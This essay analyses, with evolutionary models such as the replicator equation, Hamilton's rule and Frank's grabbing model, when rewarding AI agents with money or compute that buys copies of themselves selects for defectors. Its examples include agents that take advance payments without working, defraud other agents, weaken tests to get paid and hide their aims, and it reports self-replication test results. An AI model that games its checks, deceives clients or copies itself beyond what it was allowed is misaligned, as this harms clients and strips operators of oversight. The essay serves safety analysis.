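# When does rewarding AI agents with the means to copy themselves select for defectors?

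## Rewarding agents with the means to copy themselves

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by acting on its own. It can browse the web, write and run code, send messages and, in some deployments, spend money. The agent's operator pays for each call to the model and for the server that holds the agent's code. An agent that controls its own funds can pay those bills itself, and if it has money left over, it can pay for another agent like itself. The number of agents of each kind then depends on what each kind earns, and the theory that biologists developed for populations of organisms starts to apply.

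A reproductive reward is a payment in something that an agent can turn into copies of itself, such as compute, money or permission to start new instances. It is easy to confuse with a score. Suppose 100 agents write software for clients and their operator ranks them on a leaderboard. The best agent has the highest number beside its name, and tomorrow the same 100 agents are at work. Now suppose the operator pays a dollar a point and lets agents buy new instances at $50 each. Tomorrow's population contains more agents like the high scorers, although nobody has retrained or edited anything. (A score can have the same effect at one remove. If the operator deletes the ten worst agents and duplicates the ten best, the points have bought copies, with a human doing the buying.)

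### What evolution requires of a software agent

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents in those differences (inheritance), and some of the differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves (unequal reproduction). None of these conditions requires genes or living things, so a population of programs that meets all three will also evolve.

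A reproductive reward supplies the third condition. The other two depend on what passes from an agent to its copy, and a software agent can inherit through four channels. One is the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Agents that rent the same commercial model have the same weights, but they can still differ in the other three channels: their prompts (the standing instructions each agent starts from), the memory files where they keep notes on past work, and the code that connects the model to its tools. Some agents inherit nearly everything through these three channels. The essay *Personality self-replicators* makes this point about agents like OpenClaw, an open-source system in which a few text files define the individual agent. Copying those files copies the agent, and the copy can keep renting its model from the same supplier.

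Notes alone can change how well a descendant performs. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had small models leave notes for later copies of themselves, without changing the weights. The first generation succeeded at one setup task 45% of the time, and some later generations succeeded up to 84% of the time (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

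Agents vary even though computers, unlike cells copying DNA, copy files exactly, because agents' files change between one copying and the next. A parent may rewrite the prompt before passing it on, and two identical agents that work for different clients end up with different memories. Their copies inherit these changes. Such inheritance of traits acquired in life, called Lamarckian, is rare in biology. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that, when learning is effective enough, a population that inherits what its members learned adapts faster than one that relies on selection alone. Selection alone can only spread behaviour that some individual already has, so if the best behaviour starts out rare, it can take arbitrarily long to spread.

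Whether the three conditions hold therefore depends on the whole deployment. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that a risk assessment will miss this if it covers only whether a model is capable, biased or deceptive, because the same model can be part of a system that evolves or one that does not. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect current trends to soon produce AI systems that undergo Darwinian evolution, though the philosopher Maarten Boudry considers this overstated.

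### The replicator equation

Some vocabulary makes the arithmetic easier to follow. A variant is a set of agents that share an inherited difference in weights, prompt, memory or code that affects behaviour. A lineage is one agent and all the copies descended from it. A variant's fitness is the expected number of copies that each of its members leaves in the next round, compared with other variants. (An agent that simply keeps running counts as one copy.)

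The replicator equation describes how a variant's share of the population changes. In words: next round's share is this round's share, multiplied by the variant's fitness and divided by the average fitness of the population. With $p$ for the share, $w$ for the variant's fitness and $\bar{w}$ for the average,

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{w}{\bar{w}}$$

For populations that change continuously, theorists write the same idea as $\dot{p} = p\,(f - \bar{f})$, where $f$ is the variant's growth rate and $\bar{f}$ is the average. In both forms, a variant gains share when it does better than average and loses share when it does worse.

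Take 100 agents, of which ten cheat in some way that brings in extra money. Each cheat leaves 1.2 copies per round and each honest agent leaves 1.0. Average fitness in the first round is 0.1 × 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.02, so the cheats' share goes from 10% to 0.12 / 1.02, or 11.8%. Repeating the step gives:

| Round | Cheats | Honest agents | Cheats' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 12 | 90 | 11.8% |
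| 6 | 30 | 90 | 24.9% |
| 12 | 89 | 90 | 49.8% |
| 18 | 266 | 90 | 74.7% |
| 24 | 795 | 90 | 89.8% |

The honest agents' share collapses in this example even though their number never falls. Capping the population would not help them. If the operator has room for only 100 agents and removes the surplus at random each round, the percentages in the last column stay the same on average, but some honest agents are now removed.

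The ratio of cheats to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round, so it reaches 1 to 1 after about 12 rounds, because 1.2 to the 12th power is about 9. A single cheat among a million agents would need about 76 rounds to reach half the population, so being rare delays cheats only briefly if a round lasts hours or days. The size of their advantage matters more. With 1.02 copies instead of 1.2, the ten original cheats would need about 111 rounds to reach half the population.

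Imperfect inheritance also slows the spread of cheating, and can stop it. If one in six of a cheat's copies were honest, for example because the operator restored the original prompt in some new instances, each cheat would leave only 1.0 cheating copies per round and the variant would stop spreading.

A lineage that makes more copies on average can still shrink if luck affects all its members at once. In Lo and Zhao's model, every member of the population faces the same conditions in a given round, and a lineage that always makes the same bet eventually dies out in a round when the bet fails. Growth compounds over many rounds, so a simple average can mislead. If a trick yields 1.6 copies in a good round and 0.5 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely, the average is 1.05, better than an honest agent's steady 1.0. But one good round and one bad round together multiply the lineage by 0.8,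 so it shrinks over time. Cheats face this risk when they all rely on one loophole, because a platform that closes it hits all of them at once, but not when they use many different loopholes.

The calculation does not depend on what an agent wants. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one has an extra line telling the agent to ask for payment in advance where the client allows it. Agents with that line get paid sooner. If a script on the operator's server copies any agent whose balance passes $150, agents with the line get copied sooner, and after a while most agents have it. None of them was trying to reproduce, and they need not know that the script exists. Questioning them about their plans would reveal nothing, because they have no plans to reproduce.

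In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illicit or grey-market work pays much better than compliant work, and drift into it even though its developers did not intend this. That agent changes by learning from its own results. Selection can move a population in the same direction even if no agent learns, provided some agents happen to differ at the start.

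### Three kinds of defection

A defector is a variant that raises its own share of copies by lowering the output of the group or the benefit to the people it serves. An agent that does shoddy work and loses its clients harms people, but it isn't a defector, because it leaves few copies. Nor is an agent that finishes jobs with half the computing and passes on the saving, since its clients gain even though it may crowd out its rivals. The definition doesn't require intent, so an agent can defect by accident, through a quirk of its prompt.

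Defectors can gain in three ways, two of which appear in one example. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, a LessWrong essay whose scenarios are explicitly illustrative, follows a coding agent that takes freelance jobs. It earns $40 on its first job and spends $30 on computing. It is instructed to start a copy when its balance passes $150, and to give the copy $50 and what it has learned. Thousands of descendants later, one agent finds that some clients will pay 20% in advance. It takes the money, does no work and moves on to the next client, and it has replicated dozens of times before the platforms notice.

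An agent that takes an advance and never does the job is withholding from the people it serves. In the essay's figures, a 20% advance on a $40 job is $8, less than the $10 an honest agent clears. But the honest agent has to build something first, while the defector can collect its next advance almost at once. Copies depend on earnings per day, so the defector can spread even though it earns less per job. Milder versions, such as skipping checks the client will never see, work on the same principle and are harder for the client to notice.

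The essay's defectors then start taking from other agents. They post fake jobs, collect the finished work and vanish without paying. The victims have spent money on computing and earned nothing, so the defectors' gain comes directly out of other agents' capacity to make copies. Drawing more than a fair share from a common computing budget would be another way of taking from other agents. These victims can at least notice and respond. In the story, agents that have been cheated twice begin building escrow and reputation services.

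The remaining way to gain is to falsify the measure that sets payment. Whoever pays an agent has to go by something observable, such as tests passed, hours logged or a client's rating. An agent that earns money for each passing test can repair the program or weaken the test. Defectors who do this are the most troublesome for an operator, because they have altered the evidence the operator would use to find them and so look like the best workers.

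A measure can also be wrong without anyone falsifying it. Lo and Zhao modelled agents that generate variants of themselves and keep whichever one an evaluator with the wrong target rates highest. Measured performance kept improving while real behaviour settled on the wrong thing, and this happened faster when agents generated more variants. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly. Agents under reproductive reward may not get even that correction, because if the faulty measure also decides which agents get the means to copy themselves, real outcomes have no separate influence on which agents multiply.

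All of this assumes that defectors have an advantage. Whether a particular trick yields 1.2 copies depends on what resources it uses, who catches it and which agents defectors interact with. This last factor includes relatedness, which is how much more likely interacting agents are to share a variant than agents drawn at random.

### Agents that pay for their own existence

Conway Research has already built an open-source project, *Automaton* (2026), around this loop. It gives each agent a cryptocurrency wallet and charges it for computing. As the balance falls, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks, and at zero it stops. A successful agent can rent a new machine, put money in a child's wallet, write the child's first prompt and leave it to run. Agents can also edit their own code. According to the project's description, "Selection pressure decides which lineages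 survive," and the design includes all three of Lewontin's conditions.

Its designers also saw the risk of defection. Every child inherits a constitution of three laws that agents cannot edit. The laws forbid harm and deception, allow agents to earn only through honest work, and require an agent to die rather than break the first law. Fixing the text is sensible because selection needs variation (Lewontin's second condition), and a fixed text cannot vary. But agents can still vary in how closely they follow it, since their prompts, notes and most of their code can change. An agent's survival depends only on its balance, so a dollar from fraud keeps it running as long as a dollar from honest work. The project's description covers only the design and gives no figures on how many agents have covered their costs or how many have had offspring.

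Qu and colleagues give a general scheme for such projects. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates the resources for its own operation without ongoing human participation, and they describe four levels of progress toward it. At the first level, agents depend on a sponsor. At the second, their expected revenue covers the cost of model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Money at this level buys running time but not yet copies, so shutting down an agent's only host stops it, whatever its balance. The third level adds replication, which lets a lineage outlast the loss of any one instance if new instances start faster than they can be taken down. The fourth adds self-modification.

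The scheme doesn't specify who owns the earnings, which matters a great deal for selection. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies share one, or each keeps a private wallet and pays the developer a tax once its balance passes a threshold. With separate wallets, as in Automaton, an agent's earnings pay for its own descendants, so the link between payment and copying is as tight as possible. A shared wallet weakens that link because one agent's earnings can pay for another's copies. It also creates a common pool that a defector could overdraw. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first, since developers profit from them.

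It is less clear how close agents are to covering their own costs. In March 2026 Qu and colleagues cited benchmarks in which agents earned enough on a range of tasks to cover their operating costs, and one agent that reportedly made about $200 in a week from some 2,000 blog posts. But they noted that most benchmarks set one isolated task at a time, whereas a self-funding agent has to keep finding work on platforms that ban automated accounts. They also pointed out that most systems like Spore.fun, a project that lets agents reproduce and compete in a shared environment, depend on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins.

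AI models have improved quickly on tests of whether they can copy themselves without anyone's cooperation. *RepliBench*, a set of evaluations by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, found no credible threat of self-replication when the strongest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But on 15 of 20 families of component tasks, that model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that end-to-end success had risen within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's (Live Science, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*). The researchers had told the models to replicate and used deliberately vulnerable systems.

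In October Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. According to Nolan, Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, objected that the experimenters had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords.

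Kurtzer's objection is fair, but it concerns copying against the wishes of whoever owns the machines. An agent rewarded with a funded account and permission to open new instances can copy itself by placing an order, without any of the abilities that these tests measure.

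## Breeding by humans and open competition

Whether a reproductive reward favours defectors depends first on who decides which agents get copied. A script that copies every agent whose balance passes $150 will copy a cheating agent as readily as an honest one. A person who reviews each agent first can refuse to copy the cheat, in which case cheating earns money but no copies. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, but mostly about whole AI models rather than agents with their own wallets, so their arguments may not fully apply here.

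### From competition to selfish traits

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023) made the pessimistic case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that hand decisions to AI will outdo rivals that insist on checking every step, so agents will gain autonomy even where people would rather keep control. He also argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Users will adapt agents to different jobs and give some of them looser rules than others. Developers will build on what worked, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. People will buy and imitate the successful agents. Accuracy helps an agent spread, but so does merely looking useful or being hard to switch off.

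Most of this would be true of any product. To get from there to selfishness, Hendrycks compares two agents, one with the rule "never break the law" and one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first one has and some extra ones, so it will generally do better. (Extra options can also be a handicap, since a client may prefer an agent that it knows cannot cheat.)

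The last premise is that the mechanisms behind cooperation in nature will not protect people. Animals return favours, but highly capable AIs would gain little from human favours. Animals also help their kin, and an AI's kin are other AIs. Groups that cooperate internally can beat groups that don't, but once humans contribute nothing, an all-AI group will beat a mixed one. The point about favours assumes that AIs no longer need people. An agent that depends on clients' payments still does, so its clients have some leverage over it for now.

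Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often to others' detriment and regardless of the agent's intent. An agent that does a job more cheaply and puts a person out of work is selfish in this sense. It is not a defector if its clients gain, so even if the argument about selfishness is right, how common defectors become remains an open question.

### The comparison with domestic animals

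In reply, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses a minimal definition that includes breeding when he claims that AI will undergo it, but relies on the example of wild animals, which evolved without anyone choosing which ones bred, when he claims that it produces selfishness.

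Boudry and Friederich make the difference precise with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Evolution in the wild proceeds by small changes, mostly passed from parent to offspring. AI developers make large changes by design, borrow freely from competitors, and have some idea of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich consider it most important that people choose which systems to keep. Even if the variation were random, people's preferences would determine what spread.

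Under their proposed test, a population is domesticated if people decide which members reproduce, and feral if its members have escaped that control. House cats are a borderline case because most of them choose their own mates. AI models easily pass as domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in competition with other models. But domestication does not make a system safe, because an army could breed AI systems for lethality, just as some people have bred dogs to fight.

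Boudry and Friederich also consider an agent that understands how people select AIs and hides its selfish aims until it has spread. They answer that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, it would take many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without designers selecting against the trait at any stage. This is a good answer to the scheming agent. But an agent that weakens its tests because of a quirk in its prompt has no aims to hide, and a breeder who goes by results will copy it.

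The critics largely agree with Hendrycks about the danger in one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection could produce the traits he fears. An agent that rents a server and funds its own child comes close to this case. Very intelligent agents might plan their own evolution instead, but this would help people only if the agents planned with people in mind.

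### Breeders who have to compete

Hendrycks had anticipated the breeding objection in an appendix, arguing that people select AIs under competitive pressure. A company that picks the safer agent and loses its customers will soon go out of business, so people mostly select the agents that keep them competitive. Hendrycks therefore sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. A careful breeder also cannot stop others from building more selfish agents, and once people depend on an agent, they may be unable to withdraw it.

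Air travel is the best counterexample, because airlines compete hard and flying has still become much safer. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation, better engineering, passengers who care about safety, and the cost of failure. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security lapses, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt the airline. Hendrycks also cites aviation as a success for regulation, noting that deaths in US commercial aviation fell 95% in 20 years. So both sides accept that competition can reward safety when failures are visible and expensive for the seller.

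Some defections by AI agents are discovered much sooner than others. A client soon notices a stolen advance payment but may learn of a skipped security check a year later or never. By then the agent may have thousands of descendants, whereas Pan Am could not multiply while its crash was still being investigated.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues made a similar distinction in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their breeder scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment, and success means leaving the most copies.

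They trust breeders less than Boudry and Friederich do, and Boudry quotes their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Farmers bred animals for milk or fur, which did not make the animals harder to control. Developers, however, breed AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals only because their own cognitive ability is superior. Selection also happens at several stages. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its models may then select for engagement, and attackers for the ability to cause damage. Finally, any imperfect attempt to eliminate evolving agents will favour those that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

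This last objection helps to explain why their main recommendation is so strict. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute behind the work, they want "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction. If controls stopped 95% of unauthorised copying, the copies that got through would found the next generation.

Boudry replied that chess programs have outplayed grandmasters for decades without becoming any harder to control. Selection by many separate people is also not the same as blind selection. Thousands of uncoordinated people bred medieval crops and dogs, and because they wanted different things, they produced great variety and no single selfish type. Neither comparison fits a reproductive reward very well. Chess programs don't earn copies of themselves by winning. And selectors with different tastes can still exert the same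 pressure if they all pay through one platform and rely on the same ratings, because a trick that inflates the ratings will work on all of them.

The debate continued in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that breeders of complex AI can test only its outward behaviour, so they are likely to miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that this carries some risk but pointed out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing about genes. That is true, but an AI agent, unlike a puppy, can be copied thousands of times before its breeder sees its faults.

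Boudry also argues in the essay that today's language models do not really deceive, because a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it fools anyone. The spread of a moth's genes, by contrast, does depend on whether the false eyes on its wings fool predators, although the moth understands nothing. Boudry's claim about language models seems right for an ordinary chatbot in a single conversation, but a reproductive reward changes that. If a client pays an agent for work it only pretended to do, and the agent spends the money on a copy of itself, its propagation depends on having fooled the client, so the deception is real by Boudry's criterion. Boudry would presumably not object to this conclusion, having endorsed a ban on releasing self-replicating agents in this essay and predicted in the earlier one that some will eventually get loose.

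### Matching what people reward

Even a conscientious breeder may reward good conduct only some of the time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection works in that case. Each agent chooses between a task action, which gets the job done, and a conduct action, which respects a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every agent. Each agent that took the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies, and the others leave none.

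Suppose that the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. A lineage whose members always choose the task does well until the first generation that rewards conduct, when it dies out. A lineage that splits its members between the two actions always has some survivors. If a share $q$ takes the task action and each rewarded copy leaves two copies, the population multiplies by $2q$ in a task generation and by $2(1-q)$ in a conduct generation. Over many generations, its growth per generation is

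$$2\,q^{0.8}(1-q)^{0.2}$$

which is highest when $q$ is exactly 0.8:

| Share taking the task action | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.16 |
| 99% | 0.79 |
| 100% | extinct at the first conduct generation |

The lineage that grows fastest breaks the rule as often as the environment rewards breaking it. If people want the rule followed every time but reward following it only 20% of the time, selection favours a population that breaks it 80% of the time. If they never reward breaking it, the best share of rule-breakers is zero. Brennan and colleagues warn that a badly designed environment shapes agents as effectively as a well-designed one.

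The result depends on all copies being rewarded for the same thing in any given generation. Suppose instead that each agent has its own client, and one client in five, at random, rewards conduct. A large population then multiplies each generation by $2(0.8q + 0.2(1-q))$, which is 1.36 at $q = 0.8$ and 1.6 at $q = 1$, so agents that always ignore the rule grow fastest. Under the model's assumptions, an occasional crackdown across a whole platform would therefore keep some rule-followers in the population, but rewarding conduct equally often at randomly chosen clients would not.

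Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of building an agent. If an agent has fixed weights for task and conduct, and the task has any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it. An agent can instead count which action has brought rewards in each kind of situation and adjust its choices to fit. With enough experience, its choices come to match the rewards, a process they call socialization when people supply the rewards. Later training that rewards only the task can undo this. The more experience the agent has had with people, the more task-only training that takes, unless the agent has a limited memory and forgets. Such training can't undo an outright prohibition, but experience can't correct the prohibition either if the rule is wrong.

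### When a person writes only the payment rule

Many deployments would fall between breeding and open competition. Suppose an operator announces that agents earn a dollar for each software test they pass and can buy new instances for $50 each. The operator then turns to other work. Clients post jobs, a program runs the tests and pays the agents, and the agents order their own copies. No human chooses which agents to copy, although the operator set the criterion for success.

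Whether this is breeding depends on whose test one applies. For Müller and colleagues, breeders both set the criteria and control reproduction, and this operator only sets the criteria. By Boudry and Friederich's test, the agents look feral because they reproduce without supervision. But Boudry classed a similar system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as domesticated. Its coding agents rewrite themselves, and their scores on two sets of programming problems largely determine which of them get offspring. Boudry saw this as breeding because humans had set the problems, while Müller and colleagues saw it as a step towards an ecosystem.

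Unlike a fixed rule, a breeder can react to traits that nobody anticipated. Dog breeders didn't need a written policy on biting, because they noticed when a dog bit someone and didn't breed from it. The operator's payment rule stays the same whatever kind of agent spreads under it. If weakening a test earns an agent as much as repairing the program and takes less time, agents that weaken tests will multiply until somebody changes the rule.

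Even a well-intentioned operator may fail to control cheats if inspections are too far apart. In the earlier example, cheats leave 1.2 copies per round and honest agents leave 1.0. An operator who inspects every round only has to remove more than one in six cheats to make their number shrink. If a round lasts a day and the operator inspects every 30 days, the cheats multiply 237-fold relative to the honest agents between inspections. The operator would then have to remove more than 99.5% of them to bring their number back to what it was a month earlier.

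Clients still do some of the selecting, because they can refuse to rehire an agent whose work failed. The market may therefore limit defection that clients can see. It will do less to limit defection that harms other agents or falsifies the tests, because clients either aren't harmed by it or don't know about it.

Rana and Singh propose a way to assess such systems without first labeling them. They would check for variation, inheritance and selection pressure, which can come from market performance as well as from a benchmark. They would also check whether agents can start new instances and whether they can reach outside resources such as cloud computing. The operator's market meets every test except access to outside resources, and it meets that one too if agents can rent servers. For high-impact systems, Rana and Singh propose that developers keep lineage records and make every variant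 revocable, and that agents not acquire cloud resources on their own. The records would make the monthly inspector's job much easier, since the inspector could trace all the relatives of a detected cheat. They would help less if many agents had found the same trick independently.

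## When private gain outweighs shared output

The number of extra copies an agent gains by cheating depends partly on who bears the damage. An agent that overdraws a shared computing budget leaves less for the other agents that use it. If they are unrelated agents, it keeps the whole gain and bears little of the loss, but if they are its own copies, their losses cancel its variant's gain.

### Hamilton's rule

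Suppose an agent can spend $10 of its own money cleaning up a shared data file. This saves its teammates $30 in total and brings the agent itself nothing. If money buys copies at a fixed price, the agent has given up some copies so that others can have three times as many. In 1964 the evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when such behaviour spreads:

$$rb > c$$

Here $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the others, and $r$ is their relatedness. With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 30, cleaning up spreads if $r$ is above one third. Below that, agents that leave the file alone will multiply faster, and the team will earn less as they do.

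Relatedness in this rule is a statistical association. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, define it as the slope of a regression of partners' types on agents' own types. Suppose agents interact in pairs and a share $p$ of them are helpers. A helper's partner is also a helper with probability $r + p(1-r)$, and a non-helper's partner is a helper with probability $p(1-r)$, so the two probabilities always differ by $r$. If 10% of agents are helpers and $r$ is 0.5, the probabilities are 55% and 5%.

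The rule then takes one line to derive. A helper pays $c$ and receives $b$ if its partner helps, while a non-helper pays nothing and receives $b$ if its partner helps. The helper's expected advantage is

$$\left[-c + b\,(r + p(1-r))\right] - b\,p(1-r) = rb - c$$

Because $p$ cancels, the rule does not depend on how common helpers already are. It also does not depend on why helpers tend to meet other helpers. The usual reason is common ancestry, but *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the rule also covers "greenbeard" mechanisms, in which carriers of a gene recognise and favour one another without being kin. Agents that helped only those with a matching prompt file would be a software version.

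Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots whose earnings set their chances of reproducing. Robots in groups of eight pushed food items to a wall. Each robot inherited the 33 connection strengths of a small neural network, which controlled how it moved and whether it kept the reward for an item or let the other seven split a different reward. The researchers set relatedness ($r$) by cloning. Seven clones and one stranger gave an $r$ of about 0.75, and eight strangers gave 0. They tested 25 combinations of relatedness and cost-to-benefit ratio ($c/b$), running 20 populations for 500 generations in each. Sharing became common where $r$ exceeded $c/b$ and rare where it was lower. Where the two were equal, sharing drifted around its starting level of one half.

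These robots were working for a reproductive reward, so the result carries over to software agents fairly directly. But the experimenters had fixed the rewards so that sharing an item was worth the same whatever the other robots did. Agents' contributions often depend on one another, as when one writes a program and another writes the tests for it. Okasha and Martens analyse such cases by adding a bonus $d$ that each partner receives if both help. Helping then spreads if

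$$rb - c + d\,(r + p(1-r)) > 0$$

and $p$ no longer cancels. With $c = 1$, $b = 2$, $d = 1$ and $r = 0.25$, helpers gain ground only once they make up more than a third of the population. Below a third, defectors take over, even though nothing about the payments has changed. More complicated interactions need further terms, and van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, derives a family of nested rules to cover them.

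### Frank's model of grabbing

Grabbing from a common pool is a matter of degree, and the damage depends on how much everyone else grabs. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank built a simple model of this in the 1990s, and Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, still uses it as the starting point for many others. In terms of agents, each member of a team spends a share $x$ of its effort on grabbing from the team's earnings and the rest on producing them. If the team's average is $y$, the team produces $1-y$ per member, and the agent receives $x/y$ times an average share. Its fitness is

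$$w = \frac{x}{y}\,(1-y)$$

If four unrelated agents each spend 10% of their effort on grabbing, each receives 0.9. If one of them raises its grabbing to 20%, the average rises to 12.5%, and that agent receives 1.6 × 0.875 = 1.4 while its teammates get 0.7 each. The team's total drops only from 3.6 to 3.5, but the agent that grabs more leaves twice as many copies as each of its teammates.

Greed does not increase without limit, because a greedier variant also shrinks the pool it grabs from. To find where it stops, consider what happens to an agent's fitness if its variant grabs slightly more. The agent's own $x$ rises, and so does the average $y$, both because the agent belongs to the team and because some teammates may share the variant. The chain rule from calculus adds the two effects:

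$$\frac{dw}{dx} = \frac{\partial w}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial w}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{dy}{dx}$$

The last factor, $dy/dx$, is how much the team's average rises when the agent's own grabbing rises by one unit. This is relatedness again, so Frank replaces it with $r$. The other two terms come from the fitness formula:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x} = \frac{1-y}{y}, \qquad \frac{\partial w}{\partial y} = -\frac{x}{y^2}$$

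If everyone currently grabs at the same level $z$, then $x = y = z$, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dx} = \frac{1-z}{z} - \frac{r}{z} = \frac{1-r-z}{z}$$

This is positive when $z$ is below $1-r$, so slightly greedier variants spread, and negative when $z$ is above $1-r$, so more restrained variants spread. The level of grabbing therefore settles at $z = 1-r$, which leaves an output of $r$ per member.

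| Unrelated lineages in the team, in equal numbers | Relatedness | Effort spent on grabbing | Output left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |

A team of exact copies does not grab at all. With four unrelated lineages, three quarters of the effort goes into fighting over what the remaining quarter produces. Everyone would be better off if all grabbed less, but no variant gains by cutting back alone. If one of four unrelated agents changes its grabbing from 75% to either 65% or 85%, its fitness falls from 0.250 to 0.247. Grabbing at 75% is evolutionarily stable, meaning that the population returns to it after a few agents of any other variant appear.

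Four unrelated agents have a relatedness of 0.25 rather than 0 because, as Frank (1996) explains in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, an agent is itself part of its team. Each of the four makes up a quarter of the team average, so it bears a quarter of any damage it does to output. Waibel and colleagues could use a relatedness of 0 because a robot that shared a reward received none of it. In a large team of unrelated agents, each bears so little of the damage it does that nearly all output disappears.

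The percentages depend on the assumption that output falls linearly as grabbing rises, but relatedness also matters in more detailed models. In *The evolution of competition and policing*, Brandvain and Wade (2007) put the same fitness formula into a model with explicit genes and compared families of full siblings with families of half-siblings, who are half as related. Selection between families against a gene for competitiveness was exactly twice as strong with full siblings.

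The model also assumes that variants can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Agents may differ by larger amounts, for example if one prompt has a line about claiming credit for joint work and another doesn't. When Frank simulated just two variants, some pairs persisted together indefinitely, apparently only if one was greedier than the stable level and the other less greedy. An operator who sees a steady minority of greedy agents therefore can't assume that they will disappear.

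### How related copied agents are

Exact copies start with a relatedness of 1, but they are less safe than they look because any one of them can change. Suppose a team of 1,000 copies each spend 1% of their effort on grabbing. One copy then writes itself a note about how to get its requests for compute approved first, and its grabbing rises to 10%. The team's average hardly changes, but that agent now receives ten times as much money as each of the others, and any copies it buys with that money inherit the note.

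The agent still shares an ancestor with all 999 siblings, but none of them has the note, and selection on the note depends only on who shares it. Similarly, a cancer cell shares nearly all its genes with the cells around it, but not the mutation that makes it divide faster.

Frank describes how the same thing can happen in a virus infection that starts from a single strain, where relatedness inside the patient is initially 1. If the virus population grows large and goes through many generations before it infects anyone else, faster-growing mutants will appear and take over. This happens even if they harm the patient so badly that the virus spreads less, because the reduced spread comes too late to stop them.

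Frank represents this with a number $s$ for how often groups compete, relative to how often members compete within a group. Stable grabbing becomes

$$z = \frac{1-r}{1-r+rs}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $s = 1$, agents spend 10% of their effort on grabbing. If members compete every day but the operator compares teams only once a month, $s$ falls to about 1/30 and grabbing rises to 77%, so close relatives can grab almost as much as strangers. Grabbing stays at zero for every value of $s$ only if relatedness is exactly 1, which is hard to maintain because of mutation.

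Agents may diverge faster than cells do, since their files change as they work. An operator can slow this by starting every new copy from the same original files, but this discards anything useful the agents have learned. Starting each new team from a single agent also restores relatedness to 1, at least for a while.

Mixing agents from several owners lowers relatedness from the start. Suppose five owners each put 20 copies of their own agent on a shared platform. A randomly chosen agent and a random member of the platform (possibly itself) then have a one in five chance of belonging to the same lineage, so relatedness is 0.2 and the stable level of grabbing is 80%. If one owner supplies 70 of the 100 agents and three others supply ten each, relatedness is 0.52.

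Relatedness measures whether partners share something that varies in the population. If every agent on the platform rents the same language model, the model's weights do not vary, so sharing them does not make agents related. Two agents with the same model may therefore count as unrelated if their prompts are unrelated.

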